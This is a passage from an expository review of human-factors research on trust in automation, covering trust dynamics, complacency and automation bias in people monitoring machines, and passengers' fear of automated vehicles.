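The milk plant had few faults, so researchers had few chances to compare the effect of a failure with that of a success. Yang, Schemanske and Searle used a task with many more such chances. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then 40 pairs, and asked which picture in each pair they had seen before. Participants chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

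On average, a correct recommendation raised trust by between 1.2 and 1.9 points, and a wrong one lowered it by between 3.7 and 5.0, so a failure changed trust roughly three times as much as a success. The aid's reliability did not significantly affect the size of these changes, but it determined how many correct and wrong recommendations people received. Final trust averaged 57 for the aid that was right 70 percent of the time, 74 for the 80-percent aid and 82 for the 90-percent aid.

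The change in trust also depended on the participants' own answers. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it led participants to correct a wrong answer, and by 1.2 when they had already been right. When participants were right at first and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one.

Yang and colleagues call this last difference outcome bias, because the advice was equally bad in both cases. They may be right, but the experiment did not randomly assign people to switch. People may have followed the bad advice on trials when they trusted the aid more, so their trust could drop further.

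### The Beta model

If every success added 1.5 points and every failure took away 4.5, trust in a very reliable machine would soon reach the top of the scale. In practice, the changes get smaller as experience accumulates. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Trust Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Interaction*, use a model with this property. It represents a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. Two running counts determine its shape:

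- α, which grows by a weight *s* after each success
- β, which grows by a weight *f* after each failure

Expected trust is α / (α + β). The starting counts represent the person's earlier experience with such technology. The model estimates these counts and both weights separately for each person.

Suppose α and β both start at 5, a success adds 1 to α, and a failure adds 3 to β. Expected trust starts at 5/10, or 0.5.

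- After nine successes, it is 14/19, or 0.74.
- After one failure, it is 14/22, or 0.64.
- After eight more successes, it is 22/30, or 0.73, which is just short of where it was.
- After the ninth, it is 23/31, or 0.74 again.

One failure has therefore cancelled out about nine successes, although it has only three times the weight of a single success. In general, the number of successes needed to make up for a failure is (*f*/*s*) × (α/β), using the counts from just before the failure. Here that is 3 × 14/5 = 8.4, so it takes nine successes.

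Suppose the person has seen 90 successes and no failures, so expected trust is 95/100. A failure lowers it to 95/103, or 0.92. This drop of 0.03 is much smaller than the earlier drop of 0.10, but it takes 57 successes to reverse. Someone with long experience of a machine loses less trust after a failure but regains it more slowly.

The weights also affect where trust settles. After many trials with a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, expected trust in this example approaches 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 3), or 0.75. For a machine that is right 70 percent of the time, it approaches 0.44. Both values are lower than the machine's reliability, but the person is not necessarily wrong to trust it so little, because giving failures extra weight is reasonable when a failure does far more harm than a success does good.

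#### What the model leaves out

The Beta model builds in three regularities from earlier experiments: trust depends on its previous value, failures affect it more than successes, and it stabilises with repeated use. However, this simple model uses only the total numbers of successes and failures, so nine successes followed by a failure produce the same trust as a failure followed by nine successes. The evidence on first impressions suggests that the order does affect people's trust.

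The model also ignores elapsed time, so expected trust is the same four months after the last trial as it is one minute after. Old evidence never loses weight either, so a person who behaved like the model would be slow to notice that a software update had greatly changed the machine.

### When the machine gets better or worse

According to Lee and See, people who start with an unreliable machine trust and use it less even after it improves. Trust is more resilient when reliability starts high and declines. This may be because people who distrust a machine don't use it, so they see little of its improvement, the same loop that slowed recovery in the milk plant. Trust may also fall steeply once reliability drops below a certain level. Estimates of that level range from 60 to 90 percent, depending on the system and the setting.

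In 2024, Rittenberg and colleagues published two experiments with an aid whose reliability changed over time. Trust fell in a group whose aid got worse, but also in a group whose aid improved from 50 to 100 percent reliability. Trust rose only when the improving aid started at 70 percent.

The weights from the earlier illustration can produce something similar. If an aid's reliability climbs steadily from 50 to 100 percent over 300 trials, it will be right about 225 times and wrong about 75 times, which brings both counts to 230. Expected trust dips in the first half, then returns to its starting value of 0.5, although the aid is by then always right. If reliability starts at 70 percent instead, expected trust ends at 0.65. A person's trust could therefore lag far behind a machine's improving reliability simply because the person remembers all of its early mistakes.

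In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of changes in a system's accuracy on 201 people, recruited online for three sessions within a week. In each session, participants searched for a house that met a list of requirements, such as a maximum rent, once with three requirements and once with five. Only one of the 12 houses on the site met them all, and finding it earned a bonus of £0.25. Participants could click through the houses themselves or ask an "intelligent system" to suggest one. Within a session, the system's advice was either always right or always wrong, and each group got a different pattern of right and wrong sessions.

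First impressions strongly influenced trust, which rose or fell slowly over the sessions. But when accurate advice followed a faulty first session, trust recovered and even improved significantly, without any apology or other attempt to repair it.

This result is more hopeful than those from the milk plant. One likely reason is that the advice was easy to check. Participants could ask for a suggestion, open the details of the house and compare them with the list, without having to rely on the system. The experience was also brief, with only two searches per session, so "slowly" here means over about six searches in a week. Someone who had put up with bad advice at work for six months might find it harder to trust the system again.

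### Trust in cars, from one drive to four months

For drivers, too, trust usually rises quickly at first and then levels off. Beggiato and colleagues followed 15 drivers through ten drives with adaptive cruise control, and their trust levelled off at about the fifth drive. *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017) also found that trust stabilised as people used a technology repeatedly.

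Trust can settle at the wrong level. Someone who has driven only in good weather, for example, may have come to trust the system too much in snow. Trust that holds steady over the ten drives of a study could also still change on the hundredth.

#### Malfunctions and warnings about them

A fault can interrupt the rise in trust without ending it. In a 2019 study that Jieun Lee cites, Kraus and colleagues put 31 people in a simulated car that could drive and overtake by itself on a motorway. Participants played Tetris while the car made seven overtaking manoeuvres, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each one. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned partway through. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but was back at 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. By the last one, it did not differ significantly from that of the participants who had seen no malfunction.

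During the malfunction, the car gave a visual and an audible signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. This was more like a system limit, which the machine signals, than a failure that the driver has to discover. The quick recovery is therefore weak evidence of how people would react if the car steered towards a barrier without warning.

Trust dipped slightly after the first request to take back control, then recovered. In both groups, trust fell after another request at the end of the drive and was still falling at the final measurement. The experiment ended there, so it is unclear whether the decline would have lasted.

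In a second experiment, with 47 people, Kraus and colleagues tested whether an explanation could prevent the dip. Some participants learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors, and practised an emergency stop. When the sensors malfunctioned, these participants' average trust barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67. Among people without this preparation, it fell from 5.60 to 5.13. Hearing about the problem did not significantly lower participants' initial trust.

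The explanation probably mattered more than the practice. In the first experiment, everyone had experienced a stop during training without learning why, and trust still fell when another stop happened. But each of the four groups in the second experiment had only 11 to 13 people, which is too few to show that an explanation completely prevents the fall in trust.

Explanations may also help with false alarms. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues found that more transparent automation may reduce the cry-wolf effect. But preventing a fall in trust helps calibration only if the earlier level was justified. If drivers trusted a car too much before a malfunction, the fall brought their trust closer to the right level.

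#### After a long break

Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*, measured drivers' trust before, during and after simulator experiments that involved taking over from the car. Trust rose during the short-term interactions. Four months later it had fallen, but it was still higher than before the experiments.

Only part of the trust people gain in a single session therefore seems to last for months. Trust also slipped over the days between simulator drives in the study by Nkusi and colleagues. Neither pattern fits a model in which trust changes only when the machine succeeds or fails. People may forget how well the car drove, or hear about accidents in the meantime. They may also give higher ratings straight after a smooth drive because they are relieved.

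### People whose trust follows different paths

Most of the numbers so far are averages, which may describe few of the people in a study. Chung and Yang looked for different types of trust trajectory among 130 participants. Each participant did 100 ten-second trials of a simulated surveillance task. They had to keep a drifting circle in the centre of one display while looking for a person in drone photographs on another, but could see only one display at a time. An automated detector warned them of threats, but it was right only 62 to 70 percent of the time. They rated their trust in it after each trial.

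The researchers then sorted participants by their average trust and by how closely the Beta model fitted their ratings. Three groups emerged:

- 91 "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust was relatively high and followed the model closely
- 25 "disbelievers", whose trust also followed the model but stayed low
- 14 "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down in ways the model did not predict

Because they distrusted the detector, the disbelievers followed it without checking the photographs on only 18 percent of trials, compared with 42 percent for the Bayesian decision makers. The extra checking did not make them significantly better at detecting threats, and it left them less time for the circle task. Their total score averaged 963 out of 1,500, while the Bayesian decision makers averaged 1,082. By the standard of gains and losses, many disbelievers seem to have relied on the detector too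 little, even though it was wrong about a third of the time.

The oscillators are harder to interpret. People are put in this group because the model fits them poorly, so it may include several kinds of people, including some who moved the rating slider carelessly. Other researchers, using different measures, have divided participants into two types instead of three, such as "confident" and "skeptical". The types are therefore best seen as useful descriptions of a set of ratings, and may not be fixed kinds of people. Participants in this experiment were not retested months later, so we don't know whether an oscillator stays one.

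Chung and Yang also tried to predict each person's type from a questionnaire. Disbelievers tended to score higher on neuroticism and to expect less from automation. A decision tree using seven such traits was right 70 percent of the time. Guessing that everyone was a Bayesian decision maker would also have been right 70 percent of the time, because 91 of the 130 participants were. Unlike that guess, the tree identified some members of the two smaller groups, but it is still a weak basis for deciding how a machine should treat a new user.

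#### Where averages mislead

Trust after the experiment averaged 3.18 out of 5 among the Bayesian decision makers, 2.26 among the disbelievers and 2.88 among the oscillators. The average for all 130 people was about 2.97, which is close to the largest group's score and hides the much lower trust of nearly a fifth of the participants. An average curve also smooths out the oscillators' swings, because one person's rise cancels another's fall.

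Small initial differences in trust can grow into large ones. Lee and See describe how an operator with slightly more trust turns the automation on, sees it work and trusts it more, while another with slightly less stays with manual control and never gets that evidence. If trust rises from 0.5 to 0.8 for the first operator and falls from 0.5 to 0.2 for the second, their average stays at 0.5. A researcher who plotted only the average would conclude that experience had no effect. Muir and Moray's finding that trust changed very little with experience could hide some changes like these.

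A single measurement at the end can also mislead. Suppose two people both finish with a trust score of 0.7, but one has been at 0.7 all along and the other was at 0.2 until the last few trials. The second may have spent most of the session ignoring the machine. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues therefore recommend using the average area under the trust curve to measure trust across a person's entire experience. This would easily distinguish these two people, but not someone who was steady at 0.5 from someone who swung between 0.2 and 0.8, so researchers who want to know how trust changes still need to look at each person's curve.

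## How complacency develops in people who monitor machines

In the simulated milk plant, operators watched the automatic pump less when they trusted it more. This is sensible up to a point, because watching a pump that works leaves less time for other tasks. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than a justified standard requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late.

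The term "complacency" came from aviation. In 1976, the coding manual for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System defined it as self-satisfaction that may make people less vigilant because they assume, without good reason, that a system is in order. This definition combines a feeling, a belief and a lapse in attention. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, notes that researchers still did not agree on how to define or measure complacency. In practice, most experimenters have measured the lapse in attention by counting how many of a machine's failures people catch.

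### The 1993 experiments

The best-known evidence comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, who tested 40 people in two experiments with a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the first, participants had three tasks at the same time:

- **Tracking:** they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window.
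- **Fuel management:** they switched pumps on and off to keep two tanks at a set level.
- **System monitoring:** a computer watched four gauges for faults, and participants had to catch any that it missed.

In the experiment described in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 participants monitored gauges that developed 16 faults in every 10-minute block. Normally the computer detected a fault, turned on a red light and corrected the problem within 4 seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on while the pointer of one gauge drifted off centre. The participant had 10 seconds to notice this and press a key before the program reset the gauge.

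The computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5 percent) for one group of participants and nine (56.25 percent) for another. For a third group, it alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes. All participants completed four 30-minute sessions and knew that the automation was imperfect.

People whose computer varied in reliability detected 82 percent of its failures, while those whose computer's reliability was constant detected only 33 percent. The two constant-reliability groups did not differ significantly from each other, even though one group's computer missed seven faults in every block and the other's missed two.

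The researchers had predicted that consistency would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form an impression of a device when they first encounter it and keep it as long as the device behaves the same way. But a computer that misses seven faults out of 16 should give people good reason to reconsider. They may not have done so because they didn't know how bad it was. If they overlooked a fault, the green light stayed on and the gauge soon returned to normal, so nothing drew their attention to the mistake.

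#### What the 20 minutes mean

The difference between the constant and varying groups was not significant in the first 10-minute block, but was significant in all 11 that followed. The 1993 paper says that it appeared after about 20 minutes. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, the varying group's detection quickly improved, exceeding 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The results therefore don't quite show that people start out watchful and become complacent after 20 minutes.

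Both groups had detected faults well when they practised without automation, so the constant group's checking probably dropped almost as soon as the computer took over. The 20 minutes is the time it took for the two groups' results to diverge, and much of that gap came from the other group improving.

For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a catastrophic failure. The constant group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the varying group.

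#### A less reliable computer with a more watchful person

The total number of faults caught depends on both the computer and the person. The table roughly estimates this total for each 10-minute block, using the average detection rates of 33 and 82 percent.

| Computer's reliability | Faults caught by the computer | Failures left for the person | Failures caught by the person | Total caught, out of 16 |
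|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 | 2 | 0.7 | 14.7 |
| Constant, low | 9 | 7 | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| Varying (average) | 11.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 15.2 |

The varying computer was less reliable on average than the better constant one, but it and the person together caught slightly more faults. This is not a reason to make good machines worse, because a computer that caught 99 percent of faults would give a higher total than any in the table even if the person caught nothing.

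#### When monitoring was the only task

In the second experiment, participants had no tracking or fuel task, and they caught nearly all the failures whether the computer's reliability was constant or varied. Constant reliability therefore seems to make people miss failures mainly when they also have to attend to something else.

In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated task to the centre of the screen to test whether people had missed the gauges simply because they were looking elsewhere. According to Prinzel, people still monitored the task poorly when its reliability was constant.

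### An earlier experiment that found no complacency

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, found no support for their expectation that a computer aid would make people complacent. Forty students each watched 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. One of their jobs was to notice when two aircraft on the same flight path were at the same altitude. Half had an aid that announced these pairs, but it failed to announce two, one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

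The 20 students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 pairs that it missed (two for each student), and the students without it caught 36 of the same 40. Those with the aid took longer to notice its first failure, averaging 28.2 seconds compared with 14.1 for the unaided group. By the last failure, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. This was the opposite of the researchers' prediction that reliance on the aid would grow during the session.

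Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suggested that Thackray and Touchstone's session was too short and that the students had only one task. The length of the session is an unconvincing reason, since it lasted two hours and the effect they found in their own study appeared within 20 minutes. The second reason fits the results of their single-task experiment. The aid's reliability probably doesn't explain the difference. The students saw 24 such pairs in two hours, so an aid that missed two was right about 92 percent of the time, close to the 87.5 percent of the more reliable computer in the 1993 study.

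The instructions also differed. Thackray and Touchstone told the students who had the aid that backing it up was an important part of their task. The participants in the 1993 study also had to catch the automation's failures, but the researchers told them to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks.

Another difference is how long people had to respond. A pair of aircraft stayed at the same altitude for 90 seconds, while a gauge fault lasted only 10. Suppose someone glances at a display every 30 seconds, and each glance reveals any fault that is present. That person will catch every fault that lasts 90 seconds but only a third of those that last 10 seconds. The same habit could look like excellent monitoring in one experiment and severe complacency in the other. (Finding two matching altitudes among 16 aircraft takes more than a glance, so the real difference would be smaller.)

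### Rare failures, repeated sessions and experts

Automation that failed several times in 10 minutes would soon be removed from a cockpit. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman therefore had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Only about half of the people who had other tasks to do noticed the failure, and detection was worse when the failure came late in the session than when it came early.

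Growing complacency could explain the decline, but so could tiredness. In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, students working without an aid took an average of 19.8 seconds to notice possible conflicts in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second, and complacency about an aid can't explain their slowing. Boredom ratings also roughly doubled in both groups.

Repeated sessions help to separate the two explanations, because people can rest in between. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), participants performed a manual flight task while monitoring simulated aircraft displays. The second of the two studies included a single automation failure over three sessions. Participants became worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience with them. They performed worse on mentally demanding monitoring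 tasks, and their performance on those tasks continued to decline with experience. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) published both studies in a journal.

Bailey also found that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well, and that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. In the 1993 study, by contrast, monitoring did not differ significantly between 56 and 87.5 percent reliability. The results may differ because the level of reliability matters more when failures become very rare. Three sessions are too few to show whether monitoring would keep getting worse over a year or level off in the second week.

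#### Does expertise help?

Most of these participants were not professionals such as pilots or controllers, but complacency has also been found in experts. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft. The aid helped when it worked, but when it failed to point out a conflict, the controllers were less likely to notice it than when they worked without the aid. Those who missed the conflict had also looked at the radar display less, which supports the idea that they had stopped checking rather than simply misjudged what they saw.

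Confidence in one's own monitoring may protect somewhat against complacency. Prinzel found that more confident people were less prone to it, but also used automation less to manage their workload. People who check everything themselves have less time for other work, as the "disbelievers" in Chung and Yang's surveillance task did.

### How not checking becomes a habit

Parasuraman and Manzey's review also sets out a model of how complacency develops. It combines results from many experiments, and works roughly as follows:

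1. A person has several things to do, and one of them is watching a machine that usually works. The machine's reliability and consistency, the person's attitude to technology, and their workload and tiredness all affect how inclined they are to leave it unchecked.
2. Attention moves to the other tasks. The person looks at the machine's raw data less often, or looks without taking much in. They need not have made a conscious decision to do this.
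3. Usually nothing goes wrong, because the machine was working anyway. The person has saved effort at no apparent cost.
4. The lack of consequences reinforces the behaviour, so the person checks even less next time.
5. When the machine eventually fails, the person has an outdated picture of what it is doing and misses the failure or notices it late.
6. If the person does notice a failure, they become more suspicious and start checking more often.

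Steps 2 to 4 form a loop that psychologists call learned carelessness, a term from work by Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt. It can develop in people who are neither lazy nor overconfident. If a machine fails at random once every 1,000 hours on average, someone who stops checking it for 100 hours has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. Checking will then seem to them to have been a waste of time, as it is on most days.

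The corrective loop in step 6 is strong when it operates. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that an aid's failures affected people more than its good performance did, much as a failure changes trust more than a success. But the loop depends on people noticing failures, and the less they check, the fewer they notice. Noticing is especially difficult during what Tan and colleagues call "silent reliability degradation", in which a system gets worse without any signal and operators have to infer the change from scattered errors.

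There is better evidence for the model's individual steps than for the full loop. Experiments show that constant reliability and competing tasks make people detect fewer machine failures, and that experiencing failures changes how people behave. To show that months of skipping checks without harm make a person progressively more careless, researchers would have to record how often the same person checks throughout that time. Bailey's study, with three sessions, is only a small step towards this.

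*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) simulates an operator with a connectionist model, a network of simple connected units. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect and the effects of varying reliability, task complexity and returning control to the operator from time to time. This shows that a fairly simple process could produce the pattern without a feeling of self-satisfaction, though a model that fits known results may still be wrong about people.

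#### Why better machines can bring small gains

The number of failures that get past both the machine and the person is:

missed failures = machine failures × share that the person does not catch

Suppose a machine fails 10 times in 1,000 hours and its operator catches 90 percent of the failures, so one gets through. Engineers then make the machine ten times more reliable, so it fails only once in 1,000 hours, but the operator becomes less watchful and catches only 30 percent of failures. The expected number of missed failures falls from 1 to 0.7, a drop of 30 percent. If the operator had stayed as watchful as before, it would have fallen by 90 percent, to 0.1.

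A smaller improvement in the machine's reliability could increase the number of missed failures. If failures fell from 10 to 4 per 1,000 hours and the operator's detection rate fell from 90 to 60 percent, the operator would miss 1.6 failures instead of one. But once the machine fails less than once per 1,000 hours, even an operator who catches no failures misses fewer than at the start.

These numbers are made up, and all failures count as equally serious. They also don't include the time the operator saves by checking less, which may be the reason for buying the machine.

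### Automation bias

While complacency concerns how people monitor a machine, automation bias is a tendency to base decisions on its advice without thoroughly analysing the available information, as Mosier and Skitka described it in 1996. It can lead to an omission error, when someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning, or a commission error, when someone follows wrong advice. The crew at Cali made a commission error when they accepted the flight computer's suggestion of a beacon in Bogotá.

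Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Bahner and others that show how closely the two problems are related. Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and suggested what to do. Participants could check the diagnosis against the system's own readings before accepting it. At one point, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

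Between 21 and 75 percent of participants, depending on the study, followed the wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked all the readings needed to expose the mistake, so most of these commission errors looked like complacency. The others had checked all the necessary readings and accepted the diagnosis anyway. Incomplete checking was more common among people who had never experienced a failure of the aid.

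The remaining errors need another explanation. From their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues suggest that people can follow wrong advice in three ways:

- They check only some of the relevant information.
- They see information that contradicts the aid, but discount it.
- They look at the contradictory information without really processing it.

Counting how often people check a machine will detect complacency only when it makes them check less often. Someone who looks at the right reading without taking it in will still seem to have checked properly.

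Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people distribute their attention. They conclude that automation bias affects both experts and beginners, whether they work alone or in teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

#### How much the aid does

People probably check less when an aid does more for them. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested this with pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. One aid showed them where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were accurate, but when the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended an action.

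Other results don't fit this pattern. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that people spent more time checking an aid that would carry out its own plan unless they vetoed it. That could be because the fixed time they had to decide differed from the other conditions. Manzey and colleagues then compared three aids with 56 engineering students. One aid only diagnosed faults, one also listed what to do, and one carried out the repairs after the student confirmed its plan. Complacency and automation bias appeared with all three.

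### How often should people check?

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have checked more often. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove this. A person watching several things cannot look at all of them at once, so they will miss some failures even if they divide their attention in the best possible way. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the optimal rate of checking and show that the person checked less often than that. A person who checks more often than the optimal rate is excessively sceptical.

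Suppose again, for the 1993 experiment, that every glance at the gauges reveals any fault and that glances are evenly spaced. A person would need to glance every 10 seconds, or 60 times in a 10-minute block, to catch every fault. With the better constant computer, there were two failures to find per block, so the person would glance 30 times for each failure caught. With the worse one, there were seven, so the person would glance about nine times for each.

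With the better computer, looking at the gauges is therefore worthwhile only if catching a failure is worth more than the attention that 30 glances take away from the tracking and fuel tasks. The participants had no obvious way to know whether it was. The researchers had asked them to focus on those two tasks, so some may have thought they were dividing their attention correctly.

The varying group had the same instructions as the constant group and caught far more failures, yet its tracking and fuel management were not significantly worse. This is good evidence that the constant group could have caught more failures without doing worse on the other tasks, although small losses would have been hard to detect with 24 people.

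*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses the objection. It defines an optimal checking strategy for this kind of flight simulation and calculates the penalty for departing from it. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Likewise, in the simple example above, people should look every 10 seconds with either computer if catching a failure is worth more than 30 glances. When the model was applied to existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred larger penalties for their monitoring behaviour than the others did.

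The space-capsule task makes it easier to define a thorough check. Participants have to click on a reading to see it, and for most faults they need between two and four specific readings to verify the aid's diagnosis. Researchers can therefore see from the computer logs who skipped a necessary reading, even if the aid happened to be right. But skipping the readings may be sensible if the aid is wrong once in 10,000 diagnoses and a wrong repair is easy to undo.

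Parasuraman and Manzey largely accept this objection. In their account, complacency requires both substandard monitoring and an observable effect on performance. Many studies still report only the effect, so readers have to judge whether the participants' monitoring was substandard.

### Is complacency a folk model?

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency is a folk model, a familiar label that feels like an explanation but doesn't describe a mechanism. Researchers who say that complacency caused an error may then explain complacency as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, which replaces one broad label with another. Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that such claims are hard to prove false, and that people apply them too readily to situations far from the original research.

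Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They argued that large bodies of experimental evidence support the criticised concepts, that researchers can measure them separately from performance, and that they help predict how people will work with a system.

The experiments support this reply because they tested predictions that could have been wrong, such as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's prediction that people would catch fewer failures when reliability was constant. Thackray and Touchstone's prediction did turn out to be wrong. Later researchers explained that result by saying that complacency depends on having other tasks to do. The second 1993 experiment tested this explanation and found that people with only one task monitored well, which suggests the explanation was more than a convenient excuse.

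Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is more persuasive when people use the word "complacency" to explain an accident. In August 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after taking off from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two people on the ground. The crew had not used the taxi checklist to confirm that the wing flaps and slats were extended, and the take-off warning system that should have alerted them was not working. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to complacent reliance on automation.

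A skipped checklist on one flight doesn't show that the crew was complacent, though they may have been. They could also have been distracted or in a hurry, or believed they had already completed it. To support the complacency explanation, an investigator would need evidence that the same pilots had been skipping the checklist on earlier flights because they expected the warning system to catch their mistakes.

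## Whether fear of the machine fades with exposure

Fear of a machine may lead people to watch it constantly or refuse to use it, whereas complacent people check it too rarely. Insurance Journal (2019) quoted Greg Brannon of the American motoring association AAA as saying that hands-on experience in low-risk settings, along with better education, should help ease such fears. He may be right, but there is little long-term evidence on fear. Much of the research measures trust instead, or questions people after a single ride.

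### Fear, anxiety, felt safety and distrust

Fear is a response to a particular threat, such as a lorry the car doesn't seem to have detected. Anxiety is a more general unease about what might happen, and some people are prone to it whatever they are riding in. Felt safety, which researchers usually call perceived safety, is a person's sense of being secure from harm. Someone who distrusts a machine doubts that it will do what they need.

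A person can trust a machine and still be afraid in it. An airline passenger may be sure the aircraft will land safely but still grip the armrest during turbulence. Someone on a slow driverless shuttle may expect it to break down without being frightened.

People can also feel safe in one way and unsafe in another. *A cross-country comparison of user experience of public autonomous transport* describes a Finnish study in which passengers on a driverless shuttle bus rated their safety in traffic as better than on a conventional bus, but their personal security on board as worse. Repeated smooth rides might reassure people about crashes, but would probably not help someone who dislikes sharing a bus with strangers when there is no driver.

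Researchers usually measure these feelings with questionnaires. In *Assessing acceptance of electric automated vehicles after exposure*, Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2019) questioned 125 people who had just ridden in an automated vehicle on a clinic site in Berlin. They used separate scales for trust, perceived safety and four emotions, including fear. They say they were the first to apply these emotion scales to automated vehicles. Other questionnaires mix the concepts. In a survey of Level 2 users, for example, the felt-safety score combined how safe, relaxed and anxious drivers felt.

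Researchers can also record heart rate or skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Both respond to excitement and effort as well as fear. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* used heart recordings and other measures to compare manual with partially automated driving on real roads, and found no difference in arousal. This doesn't show that the drivers were unafraid of the automation, because manual driving can be stressful too.

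Behaviour is also an ambiguous sign of fear. A driver whose foot hovers over the brake may be scared, or may just be following instructions to stay ready.

### Why repeated exposure might reduce fear

Psychologists treat phobias by repeatedly exposing patients, in safe conditions, to what they fear. Each time the expected harm doesn't happen, the patient has less reason to expect it. Fear can also subside during a single exposure, which psychologists call habituation.

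A simple learning rule shows how this could work in a driverless car. Suppose a passenger's expectation of harm starts at 0.5, and each ride moves it a fifth of the way towards 0 if the ride is uneventful or 1 if the passenger experiences harm. After five uneventful rides, it has fallen to 0.16. If the car then brakes so violently that the passenger experiences it as harm, the expectation rises to 0.33, about where it was after two rides. After three more uneventful rides, it falls to 0.17, close to its level before the braking.

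These numbers are made up, and the rule gives a fright and a quiet ride equal weight. If frights carry more weight, as failures do for trust, fear would return more strongly and fade more slowly.

*Treating patients with driving phobia by virtual reality exposure therapy* provides some evidence that exposure reduces fear. Patients completed four sessions in a driving simulation, averaging three drives per session of about 20 minutes each. Their fear ratings fell during each session. The share of patients who reached at least 6 on a distress scale was 93 percent in the first session, then 79, 86 and 71 percent in the next three.

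The rise in the third session came when patients moved on to harder scenarios, and their average peak distress was as high as in the first session. Getting used to one situation did not fully protect them in a harder one, so someone who has become calm in an automated car on the motorway might be frightened again at a busy junction. However, these patients were afraid of driving, not automation, and judging by the percentages, there were only about 14 of them.

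Repetition does not always reduce fear. In *Reliability of repeated exposure to the human elevated plus-maze in virtual reality*, participants explored a raised, cross-shaped walkway adapted from an anxiety test for rodents. They reported more anxiety the second time. The maze did not seem significantly more real, so greater realism probably does not explain the increase. Knowing what was coming may have made them more anxious. People who were more anxious than others on the first visit also tended to be more anxious on the second.

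### Measuring the same people before and after

*Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America* reports a survey of 85 older adults before and after they rode in an automated shuttle. After the ride, they were less suspicious of automated vehicles, trusted them more and thought them more reliable. Their intention to use such vehicles also seemed to rise, but this change was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

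Suspicion is closer to distrust than to fear, so this study doesn't show that frightened people became less afraid. People who agree to ride in an experimental shuttle may not be very frightened of it. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the ride from the effects of meeting friendly staff or answering the same questions twice.

People can become less worried about a machine even when their judgement of its safety barely changes. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, younger and older participants encountered an automated vehicle with an external display for communicating with pedestrians. Both groups were less worried afterwards about interacting with such vehicles. The older participants also judged the vehicles to be safer, but the younger participants' judgements did not change significantly. The experiment doesn't separate the effect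 of the display from the effect of encountering the vehicle.

Studies of people who have used automated driving differ on whether trust rises or falls with use. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2023) cites examples of both in its review of earlier work. In a 2021 study by Metz and colleagues, trust and felt safety rose with repeated use of an automated motorway system, while people spent more time on other activities and less time watching the road. In a 2018 study by Walker and colleagues, trust fell after people drove Level 2 cars on real roads. One possible reason is that people expected more from the cars than they got.

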